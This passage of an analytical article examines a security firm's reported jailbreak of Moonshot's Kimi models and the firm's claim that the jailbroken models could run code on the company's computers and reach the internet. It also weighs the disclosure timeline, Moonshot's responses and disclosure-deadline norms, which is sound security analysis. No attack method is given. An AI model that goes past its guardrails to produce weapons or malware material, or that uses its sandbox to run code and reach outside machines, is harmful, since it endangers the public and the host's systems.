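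Mindgard emailed Moonshot soon after testing the newer model, K3 Swarm. If that is K3 in its Agent Swarm mode, Mindgard tested it and wrote to Moonshot within 11 days of K3's release on 16 July. It sent the email on the day Moonshot had scheduled for publishing K3's weights. A busy launch might explain why nobody answered at once, but not the weeks of silence Mindgard describes.

The reports don't say whether Moonshot made contact before or after Mindgard published on 12 September. Publishing during talks would be harder to defend than publishing after nearly seven weeks without a reply. Moonshot probably made contact afterwards, since Wikitree describes the contact as recent and cites another outlet, Startup Fortune, as saying that Moonshot had not responded for about two months. Two months from the first email would be 27 September.

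No report says that the July email mentioned the compute weakness, so it is less clear when Moonshot learned of it. According to Wikitree, Mindgard wrote in its blog post that Kimi had produced detailed material on biological weapons, malicious code, explosives, terrorism and assassinations. Wikitree also reports the claim about running code but does not say whether it came from the post or from something Mindgard told the BBC. If the email covered only the jailbreak, Moonshot had less than 47 days' notice of the compute weakness and may have first heard of it from a journalist.

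Wikitree reports that Mindgard was confident a jailbroken K2.6 could let hackers run code and connect to the internet. This is slightly stronger than the wording in other outlets, such as bdnews24.com, which says Mindgard "believed" it. Both reports probably draw on the same BBC sentence, one of them through translation, so the stronger wording is not evidence that Mindgard had run such code. Wikitree also supports Monitor's reading that hackers would need the jailbreak first.

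### What Moonshot said

bdnews24.com, Ynet, Monitor and Wikitree all report that Moonshot is holding an internal review. They connect it with the jailbreak. Monitor, for example, says Moonshot started it after researchers got past the safety protocols of the two models. None of them says whether the review extends to the computers on which K2.6 runs.

Moonshot could finish reviewing the jailbreak without starting on the compute weakness, because the two reviews would involve largely different work. For the jailbreak, staff would test how the models answer harmful requests. For the compute weakness, they would check the sandboxes, the network settings and the records of what had run there.

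Moonshot also told the BBC that it was discussing the findings with Mindgard. Ynet reported that Mindgard had not yet confirmed that Moonshot's answers satisfied its researchers. Moonshot had therefore apparently given some answers by 1 October, but the press reports describe only one, the claim about refusals.

Moonshot made that claim in an email to Mindgard, saying that its models had shown a "high refusal rate" for such requests in internal testing. Wikitree adds that the BBC received part of the email but doesn't identify who provided it. The reports don't include the rate itself, which models Moonshot tested, or how it tested them.

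"Such requests" means requests for harmful advice, so the statement responds to the jailbreak but not to the compute weakness. Moonshot could measure how often K2.6 refuses such requests very accurately without learning whether code in a sandbox can reach outside machines.

The company also said it welcomed comments from third parties, which it described as central to building better and safer AI. This is hard to reconcile with the silence Mindgard describes. The statement doesn't commit Moonshot to anything specific, such as answering security reports within a set time.

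Ynet reports that Moonshot did not reject the findings, but Moonshot did not confirm them either. A company confident that outsiders could not misuse its computers might have said so, but one still investigating would have reason to neither confirm nor reject the findings. Moonshot may also have been thinking only of the jailbreak, which received most of the attention.

On the day Mindgard published its findings, Moonshot issued a public statement about online rumours concerning its founder and staff. The Chinese news site Huanqiu (2026), in *月之暗面：已报警* ("Moonshot: we have called the police"), reported that the company had called the rumours false and had gone to the police. The reported statement does not mention Mindgard or a security flaw, so it does not deny the findings.

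### Whether Moonshot has fixed the weakness

Searches found no announcement of a fix, no later denial and no result from the internal review. Only one of the searches was in Chinese, so they could have missed any notice Moonshot published for its Chinese customers. In early October, Wikitree, citing Startup Fortune, reported that Moonshot had not said whether it had patched K2.6 and K3 Swarm, or when it would.

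Moonshot could have fixed the weakness without telling anyone. Because it hosts the service, it could close a connection on its own computers, and customers would have nothing to install and might notice no difference. The lack of an announcement is therefore only weak evidence that the weakness remains, but without one customers can't tell whether Moonshot has fixed it. Mindgard could try the attack again with Moonshot's permission, but no report mentions a second test.

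One visible change does concern running code. As described earlier, Moonshot's documentation no longer lists the Python and JavaScript tools. If Moonshot withdrew the tools rather than just rearranging the page, it closed one way for outsiders to run programs on its machines, whatever its reason.

Moonshot has said much more about K3.1 Pro itself, which it introduced on 24 October. According to the news site AsiaOne, the company removed hacking-related data from the model's training text and from its reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice settings where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked.

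Moonshot measured the effect with its own benchmark, in which a model finds and exploits software flaws in a controlled environment. K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version trained without the restrictions. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the restricted model failed twice as often. It still scored higher than the model it replaced.

Moonshot said publicly that it aimed not to publish any model better at hacking than the best existing ones, AsiaOne reported. It planned to release K3.1 Pro's weights by 4 November. Its stated concern is therefore what people might do with copies of the model, rather than how its own computers isolate code.

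None of the sources consulted links the change to Mindgard. AsiaOne does not mention the firm and presents the announcement in the context of wider fears about AI and hacking. It also notes that China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking technology the week before. That proposal probably came too late to have caused the change, since Moonshot would have had to choose the training data earlier. Mindgard's July email came early enough to have had some influence, but only the timing suggests that it did.

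### The dispute over publication

Only Ynet reports that Moonshot criticised Mindgard for making the weakness public, and it does not quote Moonshot or give its reasons. Ynet and Wikitree both say that Garraghan defended the decision to go public, which suggests that somebody had objected, although a BBC journalist may just have asked him about it. The criticism is therefore less well established than the review and the talks, which several outlets report.

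It is also unclear what Moonshot was objecting to. Ynet refers to "the weakness", the term its summary uses for the possible takeover of computing resources, but in context it could as easily mean everything Mindgard published.

Garraghan replied that Mindgard had told Moonshot first, on 27 July, and had not revealed the key details of how it got the models to ignore their guardrails. Wikitree makes clear that Mindgard kept these details from the public, but neither outlet reports how much it gave to Moonshot. If Mindgard wrote only that the models could be jailbroken, Moonshot's engineers would have had little to work with. If its email included enough for them to repeat the attack, seven weeks was a reasonable time for at least a reply.

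One general argument for publishing a security flaw is that users can then protect themselves. A company that uploads its customer list to Kimi can't repair Moonshot's sandbox, but it can stop uploading the list if it knows there may be a problem. Hackers may also have found the same flaw already, in which case keeping it secret leaves only the victims unaware of it.

Publicity also gives a developer a reason to act. If Mindgard's account is right, Moonshot didn't answer two private emails but did answer a question from the BBC. A developer that can ignore private reports without consequences may decide its engineers have more urgent work.

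But even a report without technical details can help an attacker. Someone who had never thought of using K2.6 to run code on Moonshot's computers might try it after reading that a security firm thought it possible. If the weakness was still open, the attacks would harm Moonshot and the people hackers targeted, not Mindgard, which benefits commercially from attention to its findings.

Mindgard's efforts to reach Moonshot also look modest. The reports mention two emails about a week apart and no other attempt before the blog post some 40 days later. They don't say which address Mindgard used or whether it tried phoning, writing to a named engineer or going through an intermediary. An email from an unfamiliar British firm could easily go unread at a Beijing startup in the week of a major launch.

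Microsoft describes a case in which delaying publication worked. A small group at a workshop had recognised a "zero-day for AI in biology", a flaw that had no protection yet. Microsoft's researchers worked with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers on patches that made it easier to detect protein sequences redesigned by AI. They published only once these protections were widely adopted.

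That approach depended on the companies' cooperation. If researchers promise to wait for a fix and the developer never replies, the flaw may stay open indefinitely. If Moonshot was already working with Mindgard by 12 September, the case would count against Mindgard, but the little evidence available suggests Moonshot was not.

Garraghan's defence is convincing for the jailbreak. Moonshot can't repair the copies people have already downloaded. That is a reason never to publish the method, and Mindgard did withhold the key details. But it is a weak reason to hide that the guardrails failed, because waiting would not have helped.

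His defence of publishing the compute weakness is harder to judge. If the fault was in Moonshot's hosting, the company could have fixed it for everyone, so there was more to gain by waiting. Publishing was still reasonable if Mindgard had described the weakness in July and heard nothing, but the July email does not justify it if Mindgard had not told Moonshot about the weakness.

### Disclosure deadlines

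Researchers avoid waiting indefinitely by setting a deadline. CERT/CC, an American centre that reports flaws to the companies responsible and coordinates publication, has long used 45 days. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days the best-known alternative. Both policies date from before 2026 and may have changed since.

Mindgard published on 12 September, 47 days after its first email. A 45-day deadline would have ended on 10 September and a 90-day deadline on 25 October, so whether Mindgard gave Moonshot enough time depends on which custom one applies. Neither organisation's policy binds Mindgard, and the reports don't say whether it gave Moonshot a date in advance. Mindgard may have had the 45-day deadline in mind because it published so close to it, but this is a guess.

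Alan Woodward, a professor at the University of Surrey, told the BBC that regulation would struggle to keep up with AI. According to Wikitree, he noted that countries had needed decades to agree on a format for telephone numbers. Like Garraghan, he would rather put more effort into finding and punishing people who misuse AI. That is easier on a hosted service, where the provider has accounts and records to examine, than with a model running on someone's own computer.

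The usual deadlines suit software that customers install, because the maker needs time to write a fix and customers then need time to install it. With a hosted service, only the maker needs time, which is an argument for a shorter deadline. But a fixed deadline doesn't account for how long different fixes take. Moonshot might be able to block an unwanted connection in a day, while rebuilding a sandbox could take months.

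Outsiders also have more trouble checking a repair to a hosted service than an update to installed software, which they can test on their own computers. To check Moonshot's repair, Mindgard would have to repeat the attack on Moonshot's machines, which other customers may be using. Without Moonshot's permission, Mindgard would have to take the company's word that it had fixed the flaw.

For jailbreaks, it may be unclear what a fix would be, because a developer can train a model to resist one set of instructions and a slightly different set may still work. A deadline can push a developer to reply without ensuring that the problem is fixed in time.

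Developers don't always accept that a jailbreak is a security flaw. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, called one reported problem "a traditional jailbreak attack" and not "an architectural-level vulnerability" in a statement published by CERT/CC, although it promised to keep improving the model's protections. A developer that took this view might see no reason to apply a disclosure deadline to a jailbreak.

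DeepSeek's distinction would be harder to apply to the compute weakness. If code on Moonshot's computers could reach places the company had meant to close off, that would be a fault in the system around the model, even if hackers needed a jailbreak to exploit it. Moonshot has not publicly made DeepSeek's argument, but its remark about refusals suggests that it was treating Mindgard's report mainly as a complaint about what its models would say.

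The DeepSeek case also shows that an intermediary can get a public answer from a Chinese AI developer. Mindgard could have asked CERT/CC or a similar body for help when its emails went unanswered, but the press reports don't say whether it did. An intermediary would have been especially useful if the fault lay in K2.6 itself, because every other company hosting the model would also have needed a warning before Mindgard published.
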